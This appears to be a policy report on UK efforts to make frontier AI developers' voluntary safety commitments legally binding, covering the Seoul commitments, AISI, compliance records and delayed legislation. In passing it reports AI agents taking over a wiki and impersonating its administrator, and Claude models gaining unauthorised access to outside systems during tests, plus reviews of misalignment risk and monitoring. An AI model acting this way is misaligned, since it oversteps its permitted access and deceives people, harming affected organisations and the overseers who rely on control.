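# Making frontier AI developers' voluntary safety commitments binding in UK law on national security grounds

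## What have frontier AI developers promised, and why can no one in the UK enforce it?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. These models can write software, answer questions about biology and carry out long tasks on a computer. The threshold rises as the best models improve, so last year's frontier model has usually fallen below it. The definition comes from commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how to regulate these systems, uses much the same one.

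Since 2023, the companies that train such models, known as frontier developers, have promised governments that they will test the models for severe risks, decide in advance how much risk is too much, and hold a model back if they cannot reduce its risk enough. The UK did more than most countries to obtain these voluntary promises, but no UK law requires developers to keep them. Proposals to codify the promises aim to close that gap by turning them into legally enforceable duties.

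Most of the leading developers are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. China has several, including Zhipu AI and MiniMax, and France has Mistral AI. Britain's best-known developer, DeepMind, started in London in 2010, but Google bought it in 2014 (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the developers of most advanced models are in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. It also points to the growing number of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which are hard to control after release.

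### From the White House to Bletchley Park

Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, made the first of these promises in July 2023, as voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined two months later, as McKay reported in *Eight More AI Companies Commit to Voluntary National AI Safety Efforts*. The signatories were varied; Nvidia, for example, mainly sells chips, and Palantir builds products on other companies' models. The White House described the pledges as a bridge, meaning a temporary measure.

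The companies promised to "red-team" their models before public release, meaning that people inside and outside the firm would try to make a model do harm. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that would give a thief the model itself. They said they would share information about risks and help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, but none of these commitments required a company to stop developing or releasing a model.

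Some developers then set themselves stopping conditions. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Ahead of its AI Safety Summit, the British government also asked leading developers to publish their policies on nine safety practices, which Schuett and colleagues later examined one by one. The list starts with "responsible capability scaling", the idea that safeguards should tighten as a model grows more capable, and ends with controls and audits on training data.

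The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from the main Western developers to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, is weaker than its reputation suggests. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Developers kept the responsibility for devising and running safety tests. Governments accepted an increasing role in seeing that outsiders also evaluate models, but only models developed within their own countries, which for the UK means very few. The arrangement does leave intact governments' responsibility to protect their citizens wherever a model is in use, which helps a country in the UK's position.

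The chair's statement does not commit any named company to hand over any model by any date. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* says four major developers agreed at the summit to open their systems to testing before release, but by late April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to do so. Because the chair's statement set no terms, an outsider could not tell whether those three had broken their promise or were just slow to keep it.

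### The Seoul commitments

The next summit produced more definite promises. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments"). The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists nine American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI) and seven others: Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu AI (China).

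Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company on the list, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found the absence of others conspicuous. In February 2025 Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, also signed (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A developer uses this document to explain which severe risks it tests for, what limits it sets and what it does when a model reaches them. AGORA's archive copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered items.

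| Item | What the companies undertook | Where the wording leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks across its life, including before release | Assessment before and during training only "as appropriate"; the same words qualify the use of outside evaluations |
| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model is | A risk is intolerable only "unless adequately mitigated"; home governments give input "as appropriate" |
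| III | Explain how they will find and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds | The undertaking is to "articulate" this |
| IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold; in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all | The company itself assesses the risk that remains |
| V | Keep investing in their ability to do all of this | No amount and no standard |
| VI | Keep to items I–V and assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Resources need only be "sufficient" |
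| VII | Tell the public how they are carrying out items I–VI | Except where that would increase risk, or disclose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and the company's adherence | "If at all" |

Item IV is the central commitment. Suppose a developer finds that a new model gives a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer itself chooses the threshold, runs the tests, judges whether its safeguards bring the risk back under the threshold, and decides whether to release the model. The signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. This matters for legislation because a court or regulator needs something it can check, but the signatories gave nobody the job of checking.

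They also kept the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public. There is a fair case for this. Schuett and colleagues assume, in their own proposals for regulation, that many safety practices are immature and that developers are best placed to improve them. But it also means a company can loosen its own limits, announce the change, and still be within the commitments.

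"Home governments" are those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters, and none of the twenty signatories is headquartered in the UK. Google DeepMind works from London but signed as part of Google. The UK therefore co-wrote promises under which companies consult foreign governments and share confidential information with them. AISI, Britain's own testing body, is involved only if a home government deems it an appropriate evaluator or a company chooses to treat it as a "trusted actor".

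Some who welcomed the commitments in 2024 already thought they would need legal backing. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said in the UK government's announcement that regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, one of the signatories, called them a foundation for concrete domestic regulation.

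### What a safety framework contains

An early version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, compared the first three such policies. All three included evaluations designed to draw out everything a model can do, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The developers planned to run these tests during training, before release and after release. They named conditions under which they would halt development or deployment, and they expected to revise the policies over time. They said only that they intended to explore outside oversight.

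OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber security, and the ability of AI to improve itself. In each category, a model is rated "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so long as it said so publicly.

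By early 2025 twelve signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, though xAI's was only a draft. Publication alone does not show whether the companies followed their frameworks.

### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the part of the British state that examines frontier models closely. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers set up in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

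The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced AISI's present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says that the institute will focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. AISI also gained a team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start, so the new name mostly made an existing emphasis official. On the same day, as part of its plans for growth, the government announced an agreement on using AI in public services with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests.

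The AI Security Institute (AISI), now part of the Cabinet Office, says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their safeguards. The trade body techUK (2024) reported that AISI kept its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and published only selected results. AISI offered early warnings but did not certify models as safe or unsafe, and developers decided whether to release them. AISI has not asked for a different role. Its staff wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they were not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

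AISI sees models before release because developers agree to show them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but stresses that it has no legal power to make a company share anything.

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times also covered the reversal in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

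The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament a more reassuring account the next day. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said that ministers had worked with the developers and the US government to "retain" access, and that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In both accounts, ministers relied on diplomacy, through a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland and talks at the United Nations in New York. Access depended on the US government as well as the companies, and British ministers had no legal power to require it.

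### Why none of this binds

An Act is a law that the monarch has approved, normally after both Houses of Parliament have passed it. Before that it is a bill. Regulations are detailed rules that a minister makes under powers granted by an Act. A statutory code of practice is official guidance that has legal effect under an Act. For instance, a court may count a breach of the Highway Code against a driver even where the breach is not itself an offence.

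No UK Act, regulation or statutory code requires a frontier developer to assess severe risks, publish a safety framework or follow the one it has published. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in November 2026 that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, although ministers have been promising legislation since 2024. The committee said voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

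The gap results from government policy. By 2022, as Ritchie and colleagues describe, the government had decided to regulate the use of AI with a light touch, through existing regulators, and not to regulate the technology itself. A bank that uses an AI model to judge loan applications therefore answers to the Financial Conduct Authority, and to the Information Commissioner for how it handles personal data. No regulator has the job of asking the model's developer whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

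Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view, though it was concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, and wanted a much broader law than one on frontier AI. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that the law is patchy, that no single body coordinates it, and that it fails to target the companies that create AI systems. The committee found that these companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their products. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that wants a dedicated regulator, regards AISI's testing as disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). If AISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and ministers, but no regulator has the power to stop a release in response.

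In English law, a promise normally becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in return and both sides intend to be legally bound. The two governments gave nothing in return for the Seoul commitments, and the signatories called them voluntary, so a claim for breach of contract would very probably fail on both counts.

Consumer law comes a little closer to making the commitments enforceable. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading commercial practices and allows the Competition and Markets Authority to fine offenders. A company that promoted its safety framework while ignoring it might be misleading its customers. But the authority would normally have to show that the claim was likely to affect what an average consumer chose to buy, which is hard to show for a passage on biological weapons in a technical policy document. It would also have to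 prove the claim false, even when the wording is as loose as "as appropriate". If it won, the penalty would be for misleading customers, and releasing the model would still be lawful.

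## Have developers kept their voluntary promises?

As far as outsiders can tell, the biggest American developers have kept most of their promises. Several other signatories have missed the easiest one, which was to publish a safety framework. But the evidence is very limited, because no government checks compliance. It comes mostly from what companies choose to publish and from a few outsiders they have let in.

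### Scores on the White House commitments

The most systematic test is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies: the fifteen that signed the commitments in 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and copied the wording of each from the commitments. They searched what the companies had published up to 31 December 2024, and gave a point wherever a document showed that a company had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

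The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum members' average is more relevant to a law aimed at frontier developers than the average for all 16 companies.

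Scores also varied a good deal from promise to promise.

| Promise | Result | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% on average | Companies without such models got full marks; the eight that make them averaged 84% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average | Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks |
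| Share information with governments | 2 of 16 companies | OpenAI and Anthropic, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| Test for every area of risk in the commitments | 2 of 16 companies | OpenAI and Anthropic again |

The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for model weights, but its results section gives 22.9%. Only the 17% figure is consistent with the individual company scores. Only five companies scored any points, and none scored more than two out of three, so the average cannot be above 21%.

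A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the researchers gave a zero when a document showed too little or when they found no document at all. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well without saying how, since describing its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had published enough to earn the point for each weight-security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

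A point does not prove good conduct either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. All sixteen companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum simply by belonging to a US government consortium.

The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the combinations, and ambiguous wording was a main cause. A judge enforcing the same wording would have the same trouble. The study also could not show whether the promises had changed what companies did. For instance, every company published its models' capabilities, but they might have done so without a promise because it is good marketing.

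More recent scorecards don't measure whether companies kept their promises. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that called for a pause in AI development in 2023. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies against what a responsible company ought to do, including how it plans for AI more capable than people. None got more than a C+, but a company could get a low grade without having broken a promise.

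### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a document by a known date. Twelve signatories had a framework by early 2025. METR listed six others that had published none: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on a user's device.

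In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, still only twelve of the twenty signatories had published safety policies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The paper says the other eight failed to honour their commitment. It also cites a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any results from their risk evaluations.

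Some of the eight absences matter more than others. Inflection's matters less because the company largely stopped developing frontier models in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff. Zhipu's and MiniMax's matter more because both companies release open-weight models.

### Late reports and undisclosed incidents

The best-known dispute in Britain concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 and labelled it experimental. About three weeks later, it published a model card, a short document on the model's design and test results. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked the model.

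Both sides had reasonable arguments. Google had promised to assess its models before deployment and to be open about how it did so, but the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing results and left unclear whether an "experimental" public release counts as deployment. Google may have tested the model properly, but nobody outside the company could confirm this for three weeks, while people were already using it.

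OpenAI and xAI also released models without safety reports in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and told TechCrunch that the model did not need a report because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI therefore decided for itself which models its promise covered. xAI released Grok 4 in July. Its adviser Dan Hendrycks said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a model card in August.

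Incidents during or after testing are harder for outsiders to see. In September 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had taken over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board to work on tasks together, and impersonated one of its administrators. According to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), OpenAI seems to have known for many months before anyone announced it. Even if so, the company did not clearly break the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline for reporting incidents.

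Anthropic was more forthcoming about its failures. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cyber security tests and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

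The company deserves credit for this, and no British law required it. But its first search had missed a real intrusion, and it discovered the mistake because an outsider was about to look at the files.

### Changes to the frameworks

Developers have also rewritten their own rules. Anthropic's case matters most because it published the first safety framework and had promised to pause development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, citing collective action problems. The problem is that a company that pauses alone loses ground while its rivals carry on, and the danger remains.

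METR's policy director said the change was more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without clear-cut thresholds, risk could rise in small steps, none of which would cause alarm on its own.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, raised the same change in a public exchange with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker document, its "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply and summarises it as a defence of both changes as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed things Anthropic had done at a commercial cost, including strict filters against biological misuse and a delay to its Mythos model.

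Anthropic's revision appears to conflict with item IV of the Seoul commitments. But the commitments also let signatories change their approach if they publicly explain why, which Anthropic did. The text supports calling this either a broken promise or a permitted revision.

Anthropic made further revisions in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which includes updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to how the company reviews such reports.

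Other developers have both loosened and tightened their frameworks, in each case on their own authority. In April 2025, when OpenAI added its clause on rivals' releases, it also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and said it would address persuasion through its usage rules. Five months later, Google added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Since early 2026 a few developers have let METR examine their risk assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from 16 February to 16 March. The pilot covered the risk that AI agents inside a company might operate outside its control. The four companies had no legal duty in Britain to take part, so the pilot is evidence that voluntary cooperation can go beyond publishing policies.

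In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

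Anthropic's second risk report covered February to July 2026 and ran to 186 pages. According to a security blog's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its automated filters against chemical and biological misuse.

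Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from misalignment was low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

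If the reviewers are right that the risk is low because models are not yet capable enough, that risk will rise as models improve unless safeguards improve too.

The terms of the review matter as much as the result. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any of the text, but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

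METR looked more closely in November, when it had far more access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, since publishing them might increase the risk, but it leaves the public with METR's conclusions and little of the evidence behind them.

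In September Amodei had promised to go further and give outside evaluators, possibly including METR, the same kind of access as employees. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) criticised this comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has about 35 staff, shares a building with some employees of AI companies, and accepts free use of the companies' models, but no cash. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its regulator, Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes.

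METR has twice said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which a reviewer beholden to the company would be unlikely to do. Gyges therefore goes too far in suggesting that METR is in no position to criticise. The objections about size and authority are harder to answer.

### Does the record call for a law?

People who want the commitments to stay voluntary can point to successes. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached a danger threshold, so it tightened its security and its safeguards against misuse. The safety framework worked as intended, without a regulator's involvement. Voluntary promises also let companies try different methods and apply one approach across countries with different legal systems, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Safety tests go out of date quickly, and a company can replace one faster than Parliament can amend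 an Act.

American policy still follows this line. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, promising independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a decision to stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a positive step in many ways but warns that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

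However, the 2026 record is hard to use in defence of voluntary promises. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and most of the leading companies are based there. That law may explain some of their good behaviour this year, and nobody has separated its effect from that of the promises.

Flexibility also lets a company drop the promises that are hardest to keep. Anthropic has a good record by industry standards, yet it gave up its promise to pause. Its explanation, that one company cannot sensibly stop alone, is a better argument for a common rule than most of what its critics have written. But a British rule might not be enough, because a rival outside its reach could also carry on.

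A middle option would be to keep the promises voluntary but write them better. Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, promises suited to each kind of company, and a public report, six months after signing, on what each company has done. The newest pledges offer a chance to check whether governments and companies have taken such advice.

So far the signs are mixed. Ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, promising shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. But the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Six countries also signed, but Britain did not. On 4 December, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reported that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had agreed to the ten Dumfries House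 Principles, which are also voluntary and grew out of the King's meeting with developers in Scotland.

The documented failures are mostly failures to publish, to report on time or to allow outside checks. No one has shown in any of these cases that a developer knowingly released a model above its own threshold without the safeguards it had promised. The closest case is Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its filters, which the company says it had not noticed. The record therefore supports legal duties to disclose and to admit inspectors more strongly than it supports risk limits set by Parliament. Only inspectors with access to the evidence could find out whether the companies' own limits are working.

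## How far has the UK got towards a binding law?

British ministers have been promising binding rules for frontier developers since 2024 but have never published a draft bill. The only measure to move through Parliament is a clause about AI agents, which the government added to a cyber security bill in October 2026. It might apply to the companies that build the models, but only if ministers or regulators later decide that it should.

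### Promises and postponements

Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology secretary, made the first pledge on 4 February 2024. He told the BBC that a Labour government would replace the voluntary code on AI testing with a statutory one, requiring companies to release their test data and say what they were testing for. Two days later, in its response to a consultation on AI regulation, the Conservative government accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, once governments understood the risks better, so the two main parties disagreed more about timing than about the need for a law.

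Labour's manifesto that June promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That describes a narrow frontier law well, but the manifesto didn't say what the companies would have to do.

After Labour won the election, the new government said in the King's Speech on 17 July that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. It then listed about forty bills for the coming session of Parliament, none of them on AI. One was a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which at that stage had little to do with AI.

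Kyle, by then technology secretary, was more definite in November 2024, when he told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the next year to make the developers' voluntary agreements legally binding, and that AISI would become more independent of ministers. According to the Guardian, the government had in mind a short bill that would have required companies to give AISI their largest models for testing.

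In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had meant to publish this bill before Christmas but had delayed it until the summer to align with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would cover copyright as well as safety. He moved to the business department that September without having introduced the bill.

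By early 2026 ministers were talking as if existing law might be enough. When a member of the House of Lords asked in February how well cyber security legislation dealt with threats from AI, Baroness Lloyd of Effra began the government's answer by pointing out that data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules already apply to AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). However, none of those rules requires developers to test models for severe risks.

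The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill, but it carried the unfinished cyber security bill over into the new session, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) noted.

### A new prime minister

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026. That September, the Guardian reported that a plan for a law on testing models before release had lapsed under Starmer. Compulsory pre-release testing had been the core of the short 2024 bill, so Labour's most concrete proposal seems to have lapsed before any text reached Parliament.

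Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had been in charge of the promised bill. He moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and gave Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the cabinet table. This brought AI closer to the centre of government, but it also meant that a new team would have to write any future bill. There is no evidence that the reorganisation itself delayed one.

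In the same month, a parliamentary committee, most probably the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a dedicated AI bill. The Joint Committee wanted a law reaching well beyond frontier developers. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a narrower demand about the safety of frontier models.

Narayan set out the new government's position on 12 October, in a speech at Imperial College London and a written statement to Parliament. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said that the government would not rely on law alone. The statement mostly covered what the state itself would do. In two pilot programmes, officials had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and Narayan extended that work. Officials were also drawing up plans for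 responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and would explore how British expertise in hardware might help outsiders check developers' claims. A new AI taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, would report directly to the prime minister.

None of this put a duty on developers, although Narayan also wrote that the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. The only passage about legislation was on the cyber security bill. Ministers were "considering" how to strengthen it against AI cyber attacks and loss of control, for instance by having organisations report near misses.

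In a speech on 30 November, Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". He indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill. A dedicated bill is still government policy in some sense, but it has no date and now has to wait for other countries to agree to the principles.

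### Are the reasons for delay any good?

Ministers and their allies have given at least four reasons for waiting, and some are better than others.

The Guardian reported in 2025 that the UK had delayed legislation because of the United States. Britain depends on American models and might lose early access to them if a law annoyed Washington or the developers. This is a serious concern. In an UnHerd article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction.

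But the UK had no frontier law when developers held back that 7%, so other regulations or commercial choices must be the cause. The gap of four percentage points between the UK and the EU is a better guide to how much more developers might hold back under stricter rules, though it is still rough because the EU's privacy and competition laws also differ from the UK's. Keeping the commitments voluntary did not protect Britain's access to new models either. The White House asked developers in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI, even though Britain had no law that could have provoked the request.

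Widening the bill was a mistake if the aim was to pass a law. Copyright was the most bitter dispute in British technology policy in 2025. Musicians, authors and publishers objected to companies training models on their work without permission, and the House of Lords repeatedly sent a separate data bill back to the Commons over the issue. By tying safety testing to that dispute, ministers made a short bill wait until a much harder question was settled. Two years after Kyle's promise to the Financial Times conference, the government has introduced neither part of the comprehensive bill in Parliament.

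A more credible argument is that the science is immature, so any test written into an Act would soon be out of date. This is a reason to leave the technical detail to regulations or a code of practice, which ministers can update without a new Act. It is not a reason against passing the Act that creates those powers, and the government took that approach to AI agents in October 2026.

Burnham's reason is that AI crosses borders. Narayan made the same point in his speech, saying that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island". A British law could not stop someone in another country from releasing dangerous model weights. However, the Seoul commitments were already an international agreement of a sort, and nobody could enforce them. Another set of principles would also be unenforceable until some country wrote them into its law. Britain could also pass its own Act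 while negotiating abroad.

In the October speech, Narayan said that early nineteenth-century laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. Parliament therefore created a factory inspectorate in 1833, initially with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that institutions with deep expertise matter as much as new laws.

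The mill inspectors of 1833 had legal powers, including the right to enter a mill, because Parliament had passed an Act. AISI has over a hundred experts but no right of entry.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill the government chose for this purpose was designed to protect essential services from cyber attacks. It updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the "NIS regime"), which require operators of these services to manage the security of their computer systems and report serious incidents to a regulator. The regime covers energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital service providers. In a parliamentary debate on the bill, the government described the existing regulations as a targeted security measure and said it regulated "only where we must", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief.

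The Bill extends the regime to data centres and to managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. It also allows regulators to designate a company as a "critical supplier" if its failure could disrupt an essential service. Ministers had planned that power since at least April 2025, when DSIT published its *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement* (2025).

Organisations would have to report more kinds of incident, and sooner. They would have to notify their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident and send both a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). They would have to report a significant breach of security even if the service kept running.

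The Bill progressed slowly. The government introduced it in the Commons sixteen months after announcing it, on 12 November 2025, the date given in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). MPs gave it a second reading, the debate on its general principles, on 6 January 2026, and examined it line by line in February. It completed its Commons stages on 16 June, and a Lords committee examined it on 1 and 3 September, according to the list of stages in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

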